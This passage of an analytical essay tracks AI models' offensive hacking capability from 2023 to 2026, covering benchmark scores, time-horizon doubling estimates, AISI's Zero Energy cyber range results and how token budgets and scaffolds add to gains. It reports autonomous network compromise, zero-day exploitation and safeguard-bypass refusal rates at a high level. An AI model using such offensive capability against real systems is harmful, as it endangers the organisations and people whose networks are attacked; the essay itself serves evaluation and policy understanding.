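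The budget was also very small by later standards. A model could take 15 actions per attempt, with only the last three kept in its memory. Input was limited to 6,000 tokens and output to 2,000, apparently for each action, which would allow at most 120,000 tokens per attempt (15 × 8,000). AISI's time-horizon tests allow about twenty times as many.

By November 2025, Peters noted, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of its selection of Cybench tasks at the first attempt. Anthropic used its own setup and only a subset of the tasks, which accounts for some of the rise from 17.5%, but it is hard to believe that better weights account for none of it. In 2024, a better scaffold helped a model solve only one or two more tasks. The Stanford group let Claude 3.5 Sonnet try three times with each of four scaffolds, counting its best attempt at each task, and its score never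 rose above 20%. GPT-4o got worse with some of the extra tools.

### AISI's results from 2023 to 2025

AISI can compare models more directly because it has tested over 30 leading models itself since November 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed 9% of its apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. AISI's current comparison set has 25 tasks at that level, so the increase is roughly from two tasks to twelve.

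Models took longer to become capable of expert tasks. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* recounts that no model could complete any of them before April 2025. That year, AISI tested its first model that could.

A more than fivefold rise at apprentice level is very hard to reconcile with the idea that general hacking skill depends on continual learning. Many of the tasks are private, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise. AISI doesn't say how much of it came from better scaffolds or bigger budgets, so it can't be attributed entirely to new weights.

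### OpenAI's models, August 2025 to February 2026

The sharpest recorded jump before 2026 took three months. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. GPT-5-Codex, released between them, scored 50%, according to *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a forum post on the November release.

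OpenAI also uses *CVE-Bench*. In its original form, *CVE-Bench* (2025) has 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, each rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. No model tested at its launch in March 2025 succeeded on more than 12.5% of them, according to the history of scores in *CyberEvolver* (2026).

| Model | Release | Capture the flag | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27% | 40% |
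| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | | 87% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | | 90% |

The GPT-5.2-Codex score comes from VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth*. Faulty grading could have inflated the last score, 90%. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks in the first version of the benchmark, and *CyberEvolver* notes that a later audit found problems with how that version checks whether an attack succeeded. These problems are less likely to have produced the steady rise in scores over five releases, provided OpenAI graded them all the same way.

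OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, partly explains the November jump. OpenAI built the model on an updated base and trained it on long tasks in software engineering, research and computer use. It was also the company's first model trained for "compaction", which lets a model continue its work in a new context window when the old one fills up, over millions of tokens. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI later credited compaction for GPT-5.2-Codex's capture-the-flag results.

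Patel complained that automatic summaries lose whatever made the earlier work valuable. OpenAI seems to have treated summarizing as a skill that training could improve, much as *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggested, though only within a single task.

Compaction also makes the 76% harder to interpret. A model that can work for millions of tokens will probably use more of them, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may have had a larger token budget than GPT-5. OpenAI published the two scores side by side without giving the budget for either. The new weights were probably needed to make use of the extra tokens, but the comparison doesn't control for how many tokens each model used.

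OpenAI did not think these scores warranted a higher risk rating for the model. It rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model can develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. In November it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of this level but expected a model to reach it soon. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution.

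### Estimates of the trend

In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. The newer estimate counts from the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The next models AISI reported on, in spring 2026, performed well above both trends.

The other main estimate comes from Lyptus Research and began as a personal project. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) ran models from the previous five years on five benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. He found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months and was six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

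Peters then planned to fix the weaknesses by adding real vulnerabilities from CVE-Bench and CyberGym, running each model three to five times on each task, and paying a professional for better time estimates. The project grew into Lyptus, which Peters describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* as a non-profit group in Australia.

The finished study covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, mentions a new set of 291 tasks with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, lists the seven benchmarks used and the human times for each.

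| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Human expert time |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Write short terminal commands | 5 seconds–5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turn plain English into terminal commands | 9.5 seconds–18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Solve school-level competition tasks | 4.5–41 minutes |
| NYU-CTF | Solve university-level competition tasks | 35 minutes–6.8 hours |
| Cybench | Solve professional-level competition tasks | 37 minutes–6.3 hours |
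| CVE-Bench | Exploit real flaws in web applications | 2.4–4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Trigger real memory flaws in programs | 2.8–6.5 hours |

With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both had 50% time horizons of a little over three hours. The Decoder gives GPT-2's horizon as 30 seconds. Lyptus estimated that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, and every 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

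The first of these can be checked from the endpoints alone. GPT-5.3-Codex's 3.1 hours is 372 times GPT-2's 30 seconds, which is about 8.5 doublings (log₂ 372). GPT-2 came out 84 months earlier, so each doubling took about 9.8 months on average.

Lyptus also gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens, and its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The higher figure deserves less weight than the others because Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, and the model would have solved some of them on a second try even without the bigger budget. The figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in the table takes 6.8 hours.

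### Why the estimates differ

Converting each doubling time of d months into a yearly growth factor, 2^(12/d), shows how far apart the estimates are.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Previous five years | About 5 months | 5.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
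| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

The estimates differ mainly because they start at different dates. Lyptus's two figures come from the same study and differ only in which models they include. Progress sped up, so estimates that start later show faster growth. AISI's February estimate starts latest and is the fastest. The estimates are based on few models and can change quickly, as when AISI's figure fell from 8 months to 4.7 in a single quarter.

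The estimates since 2019 are also hard to compare because the horizons of old and new models reflect different skills. The shortest tasks in the Lyptus study require terminal commands, so GPT-2's 30-second horizon reflects a little skill with a command line, while GPT-5.3-Codex's three-hour horizon reflects real exploitation. I would put much more weight on the figures for recent models, which at least measure similar skills.

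The human times changed too. Between Peters's first study in July 2025 and the models of February 2026, the best horizon rose from six minutes to about three hours. That is roughly five doublings in seven months, which should have taken about two years at his rate of one doubling every five months. Most of the difference must come from the method. Peters had taken many of his human times from Cybench, which records how long the fastest team in a competition took. He later agreed with a reader that these times aren't comparable with ordinary human ones and could be a significant reason his horizons were so low. Cybench's times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours, while Lyptus's times for the same benchmark range from 37 minutes to 6.3 hours. The narrower range lengthens the horizon of a model that solves only the easier tasks, and it can also make progress between models look slower.

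The success threshold may matter little for the growth rate, since AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% in November 2025. A very rough adjustment for the threshold brings the two research groups' horizons close together, which suggests that they disagree less about the models than their headline numbers imply. If hacking resembles software work, where 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, Lyptus's 3.1 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 31 to 47 minutes. AISI's 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes, and four months of growth at AISI's February rate would bring that to about 29 minutes.

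### Long attacks in early 2026

These trends come from self-contained tasks, and the same models did much worse when they had to carry out a whole attack. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in its *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on individual tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios in a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. Its performance fell when a task needed prolonged coordination or well-timed decisions.

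RAND's results were more impressive, though they also concern separate challenges. In an earlier study, people had struggled with RAND's tasks, and help from 2025 models made no statistically significant difference. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and it solved every capture-the-flag task in under an hour. Both the models and the setup had changed. An agent now did the work that a person had previously done with a model's advice, so the people may have limited the results in the first study.

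According to Resilient Cyber, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, but it never finished the attack. This result fits Patel's milder prediction, that models improve faster on tests than at whole jobs, better than the scores on short tasks do. As of March 2026, no model had taken over even an undefended network of this size from start to finish in AISI's tests.

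## Measured skill by release, April to December 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete the attack. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, because no earlier model had finished that range.

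AISI noted that a jump like this can come from a later version of the same model, without a new release. The later version had different weights, so the improvement isn't a sign of continual learning.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had also tested by the end of April, was about as good as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, though the news site gentic.news had earlier reported two. On expert-level narrow tasks, gentic.news gives GPT-5.5 a score of 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%. AISI has so few expert tasks that a single lucky attempt could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and even the 19-point gain over GPT-5.4 amounts to only one or two tasks. Still, two developers reached a similar level within a month of each other, so the jump probably didn't depend on something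 specific to Anthropic.

### How far Mythos Preview was above the trend

AISI's February estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, gives a rough idea of what to expect from a model released in April. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes and came out 6.3 months before Mythos Preview. Starting from there, the trend predicts

16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes.

With the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six under the same cap, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

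A model with a 40-minute horizon at 80% reliability would sometimes solve much longer tasks, so the fair question is how often it would solve an eight-hour one. If the model's 50% horizon is five times as long as its 80% horizon, in line with METR's software results, it comes to 200 minutes, and β is ln 4 / log₂ 5, or about 0.6. The logistic curve then gives the chance of solving a 480-minute task:

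p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × (log₂ 200 − log₂ 480))) ≈ 32%.

So a model on the February trend should have failed about two-thirds of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, and Mythos Preview failed none.

This calculation starts from one model, which may be above or below the trend line. If Sonnet 4.5 was unusually weak for its date and the trend line was at 64 minutes when it came out, four times its actual horizon, the trend would predict an 80% horizon of about 160 minutes in April and a success rate of about 60% on eight-hour tasks. Mythos Preview is well above the trend even under this generous assumption.

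A bigger worry is that there are only six long tasks, which could happen to suit the newest models. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one.

### Zero Energy

By then AISI needed harder tests, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with a built-in way through. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The technical report, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), examines whether a model can find and exploit a route by itself.

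According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The reviewers found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

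The company's Windows machines are split among three Active Directory forests, for corporate work, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what, and an administrator of one forest doesn't automatically control the others. The network has single sign-on and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration. It signs or encrypts internal traffic, and endpoint protection monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

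Each run began on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The model could reach the network but had no login details for the company's domains. The model's goal was to recover the NT hash of the password for the research domain's built-in Administrator account. Windows stores this scrambled form of the password, and an attacker who obtains it can often log in without learning the password itself. AISI told the model only the goal. It turned off internet access and monitored the model's actions to keep them within the test.

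AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Released (2026) | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

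Twelve successes in twelve runs make a low success rate unlikely, though they don't prove that the model never fails. A model that succeeds in 78% of runs on average would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

The range had no planted route, so AISI couldn't be certain beforehand that it had a solution, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might have meant only that the network was secure. The Astra models' successes showed that a solution existed and that Sol had missed it.

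### How the models solved it

According to AISI's technical report, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They combined what they learned from different systems, and their work drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. (On The Last Ones, a model can get a long way by recognising the weaknesses that the designers left for it.)

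The models had no internet access, so they can't have looked up other people's exploits, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing. An Astra model could still draw on published techniques from its training, but no walkthrough of Zero Energy existed for it to memorise. AISI says the model had to identify attack paths that nobody had placed there.

These runs also weaken the sceptical argument about frozen models. GPT-6.2 Astra's weights stayed the same throughout a run, yet it learned enough about an unfamiliar network in about 15 hours to take it over. Assuming AISI ran the attempts independently, the model began the twelfth with no memory of the first eleven, like a new student in Patel's saxophone analogy, yet every attempt succeeded within a day. The model's weights already contained the general skill, and it could work out the details of the target during the run.

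The median run used 73.1 million tokens, far more than AISI allows on its narrow tasks but fewer than the limit on The Last Ones. That is also many times more than the largest context windows hold, but token counts often include the same text each time a model rereads it, so the model may not have carried its findings through dozens of full windows.

### What made the range easier than a real network

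The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which AISI's review of the range had missed. A model could forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and use them to reach protected internal services and domain controllers, the servers that check logins. AISI had intended models to break into outward-facing machines first. Mathur quotes AISI as admitting that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", though they still had no login credentials.

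The results therefore don't show that either Astra model could break into such a network from outside. They are still impressive as a test of what an intruder could do once inside, which is also where The Last Ones begins. The error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models. Unless AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a different version of the range, Sol had the same head start and still failed. AISI plans to fix the router and run tests starting both outside and inside the network.

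The range also had no security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions. It had automated endpoint protection, but no human or AI responded to alerts. In a real company, a 15-hour attack would give defenders time to isolate machines and reset passwords. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks such attacks would be detectable, but he warns, according to Diario TI, that detection helps only if defenders react in time. At the speed of the fastest run, an attack that began at midnight would finish before most offices open.

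Some of the technical defences were weaker than they should have been. AISI had to turn off virtualization-based security because it didn't work well when one virtual machine ran inside another. This included Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. The models' goal was to steal a password hash, so turning off Credential Guard may well have helped them, but AISI can't tell how much until it reruns the test with the feature on. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards, and an attacker might know of flaws those updates fixed.

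The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. It had no cloud identity provider, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate. Some of these absences make the test harder, because old systems and careless users give an attacker more ways in, though a cloud provider could add strong defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The goal was also narrower than that of real attackers, who usually want to do something with their access, such as copying files or demanding a ransom.

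The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that the public would face. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to bypass those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Other limitations mean AISI may have underestimated the models. It says better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could all improve on these results, which it considers a minimum. That seems right for a network like this one, but the models might do worse against an alert security team.

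Haigh assessed the results in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which accompanied them. According to Help Net Security, he warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. The skill also extends beyond simulations. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

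### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (the date of Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models may appear to have gone from failing every run of Zero Energy to solving every run in those eight weeks.

That would overstate the speed. OpenAI was already evaluating Astra in early August, so work on it began well before the September release and may have overlapped with work on Sol. The two may also be different kinds of product. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 models under both names, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their shared safety document. If Astra is the larger or more expensive line, some of its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from its size rather than from progress between the releases. A like-for-like comparison would need GPT-6.2 Sol's score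 on Zero Energy.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile systems, including a memory-corruption flaw in a popular database. Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, but it assumed that both models had the same price per token. The difference therefore reflects how efficiently they used tokens and doesn't show whether they belong to different price tiers.

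*GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The recent vulnerabilities may be harder, but Astra may also have seen some of the older ones in training. Irregular's zero-days are better evidence of new skill than the perfect score.

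GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are easier to compare, since they share a product line and came out about ten weeks apart. Both solved every completed run, so their success rates can't show which is better. The newer model's median run was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less. Speed depends partly on the servers that run a model, and cost depends on OpenAI's prices, so neither measures hacking skill alone. But the large drop in both time and cost suggests that the newer model needed less trial and error. At the median costs, an attacker could also run it about two and a half times as often for the same money.

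No similar comparison exists for Anthropic's or Google's late-2026 models because AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's. AISI expects to test models from other laboratories later.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's own risk ratings rose over the same period. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating in February and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. In August it said it couldn't rule out Critical, the next level up, for the unreleased Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating in September, seven months after the first High rating, and GPT-6.2 Astra now has it too.

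A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Zero Energy comes close to testing the second. AISI gave the models a goal and a hardened network, and the models devised their own approach. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on a Romanian news site, treats the behaviour AISI observed as support for OpenAI's rating. It supports the rating only in part, because the models started further inside the network than intended and no defenders responded.

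The seven months between ratings are a poor measure of how fast skill grew. High and Critical are broad bands, and a model can improve a great deal without leaving one. The February rating was also precautionary, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below the High threshold. If so, models went from the High threshold to Critical in less than seven months.

### Did 2026 break the trend?

Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee in June that the new models were no surprise. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow "a longstanding trendline" and that policymakers who were caught off guard should have been watching it.

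Meserole's main evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Meserole considers the Mythos score only slightly above the forecast.

This doesn't settle much about hacking, because the benchmark measures software engineering. Its scores also can't exceed 100%, which leaves little room for a sudden jump to show. By rising from 80% to 93%, the model failed about a third as many problems. Meserole also points to earlier discoveries of real flaws, including one in the database SQLite in 2024, 15 zero-days in the original CyberGym work in spring 2025, and about 20 flaws found by Google's Big Sleep agent that summer. These show that the ability to find flaws didn't appear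 suddenly. But they come from different projects, with different targets and amounts of effort, so they can't show whether progress sped up in 2026.

AISI's analysis of METR's data is better support for his view. The 80% horizon on METR's software tasks doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024 excluding Mythos Preview, and every 4 months including it. So Mythos Preview was only slightly above the earlier trend on general software work. A single model at the end of a series has a limited effect on the fitted rate, but a large jump should have changed it more than this.

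AISI's own cyber results, which measure hacking directly, support the other side. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's earlier trends. AISI then predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6 Astra solved it with four months of the year left. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget.

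CursDeGuvernare reports that AI cyber skill exceeded AISI's forecasts in 2026 even though AISI kept revising them upwards. These repeated underestimates suggest that the forecasters were extrapolating from a rate that was too slow. The wrong guess about Zero Energy would mean little on its own, because AISI had no earlier results on that test and the router error made the range easier than the one AISI had in mind.

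Meserole is probably right that anybody watching closely should have expected much stronger hacking models in 2026. He is less convincing when he denies that there was a jump. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which allow comparisons across time, the spring releases were far above even the recently revised, faster trend. It is harder to say whether that pace continued into the autumn, because Mythos Preview had already solved all of AISI's longest narrow tasks, and Zero Energy and The Last Ones share no scale that could be used to calculate a doubling time.

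## What the same model gains and lacks between releases

Part of this rise came from testers giving models far more tokens and better software between 2023 and 2026, rather than from new weights. Some of the highest scores depended on both the extra tokens and the better software. An attacker can add both to a model whose weights never change. If most of the progress came from using more compute on each attempt, batch retraining would explain less of it than the record of releases suggests.

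A frozen model can do better in three ways. The user can let it read and write more before ending the attempt. The user can improve the scaffold, for instance by adding a debugger or splitting the job among several agents. Or the scaffold can save what the model found in one attempt and give it to the model at the start of the next, which is the closest a frozen model comes to learning from experience.

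### More tokens

A model can use extra tokens in one long attempt, where it can test an idea, see it fail and try another. The user can also split the same tokens across several shorter attempts, hoping one works. Both approaches suit hacking because a model can often tell at once whether an exploit worked. Extra tokens help much less where a model can't check its work. AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

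In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on their private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

Under that rule, each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points for 25 times the tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling (25 ÷ log₂ 25). If the rule continued to hold, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attempt that size might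 cost $250 to $1,500.

An attacker with a valuable target could easily afford that. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan concludes that how much hacking a state or criminal group can do will soon depend on how many tokens it can process, rather than how many hackers it employs. If so, attacks could increase even without new model releases.

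But extra tokens can't make up for every missing skill. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts at a task by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts have enough tokens to finish. It then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

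### The split on The Last Ones

AISI tested several models with different token budgets on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. The results give a rough split between progress from newer models and progress from larger budgets. With 10 million tokens per run, the average reportedly rose from 1.7 of the 32 steps for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 15.6 steps.

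| Model | Average steps, 10 million tokens | Average steps, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | About 15.6 |

At the smaller token budget, new weights raised the average from 1.7 steps to 9.8, a factor of about 5.8. Giving the new model ten times the tokens raised it further to 15.6, a factor of about 1.6. New weights account for 8.1 of the 13.9 steps gained, or 58%. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 79% of the combined increase of about 9.2 times (ln 5.8 ÷ ln 9.2).

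Neither percentage is very reliable, because the steps aren't equally difficult. The attack includes reconnaissance, stealing passwords and reverse engineering, and a model that finally gets past a hard step may complete several easy ones right after it. Going from 1.7 steps to 9.8 could mean getting past one hard step or five. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem in METR's software tasks, where equal multiples of human time don't represent equal increases in difficulty. The factor of 5.8 is also sensitive to small changes in GPT-4o's average, which is close to zero. If GPT-4o had averaged one more step, the factor would have been 3.6.

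The split also depends on which change comes first. AISI stopped GPT-4o at 10 million tokens, so its result at 100 million is unknown. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while Mythos Preview's climbs steeply past one million tokens, so GPT-4o probably would not have completed many more steps. If it had stayed at 1.7 steps, extra tokens alone would have added nothing, and new weights would have added almost 14 steps at the larger budget. So the 5.8 steps that Opus 4.6 gained from extra tokens came partly from its weights.

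It may be more useful to measure the gain from a new release in tokens. Two months after Opus 4.6 came out, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining 5.8 steps for each tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about 13 times as many tokens to match that (10^(6.4/5.8) ≈ 12.7), or roughly 1.3 billion per run. That estimate would be too low if its gains slowed at larger token budgets.

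Completing the whole attack required both new weights and a large token budget. Opus 4.6 never finished it with 100 million tokens, and AISI reports that no model finished it with fewer than 30 million.

### Newer models get more from large budgets

If newer models gain more percentage points from extra tokens than older models do, tests with small token budgets understate how fast hacking skill is growing. Progress from tokens and progress from new weights would then multiply, whereas they would add up if every model gained the same amount.

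The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues compares successive releases under equal conditions, though its main experiment doesn't involve hacking. It tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All six had the same scaffold, prompts and token limits, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million depending on the benchmark. Each model attempted every task five times with automatic feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five times without it. When an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary.

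Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budget. On both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the newer model did better in 14 of the 15 possible pairs among six models (a rank correlation of 0.867 between release date and score). On HealthBench it did better in only 8 of 15 (a correlation of 0.067), about what chance would produce. With the scaffold and budget held fixed, new weights therefore raised scores, but not in every kind of work.

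For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier results. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. Five models had attempted The Last Ones. These runs used a method very similar to the controlled experiment's but weren't part of it, so they are somewhat weaker evidence.

The two sources of progress multiplied each other in the capture-the-flag results. Once a model began to succeed at all, it gained more percentage points from each tenfold increase in tokens the later it had been released. The rank correlation was 0.944, which means only about one pair of models was out of order. It was 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench and close to zero on HealthBench, so newer models' advantage with large budgets was most consistent in hacking. All ten models were still improving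 at the 50-million-token limit.

AISI's time horizons show a similar pattern. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' rose from about 2 hours to 14. The best models gained far more hours, but the two increases are close as multiples, at six and seven, as one would expect if the two sources multiply.

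The trend for the past year's best models is also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. For example, if the horizon doubled every four months at 2.5 million tokens, it would double every two and a half months at 50 million (4 ÷ 1.6). The steeper trend is less certain because the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation.

McFadyen and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate what changed over the year between the releases of the oldest and newest of the ten hacking models. For a task of average difficulty, the chance that a model could solve it in at least two of five attempts rose by about 49 percentage points. Newer models also succeeded more often on the tasks they could solve, by about 22 points, and wrote about 75% fewer tokens to solve them (10^−0.599 ≈ 0.25). On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, they wrote about 60% fewer.

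So new weights mostly made models able to do harder tasks, which a larger budget alone often can't do. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested on The Last Ones, stopped improving before it ran out of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability.

However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Someone with an older model may therefore have good reason to keep it for some jobs.

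### Better scaffolds and notes

AISI and Irregular say they can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, because using tens of millions of tokens requires software that summarises the earlier work. But when they compared old and new models with the same type of scaffold, the newer ones gained more from large token budgets. That suggests much of the difference comes from the weights.

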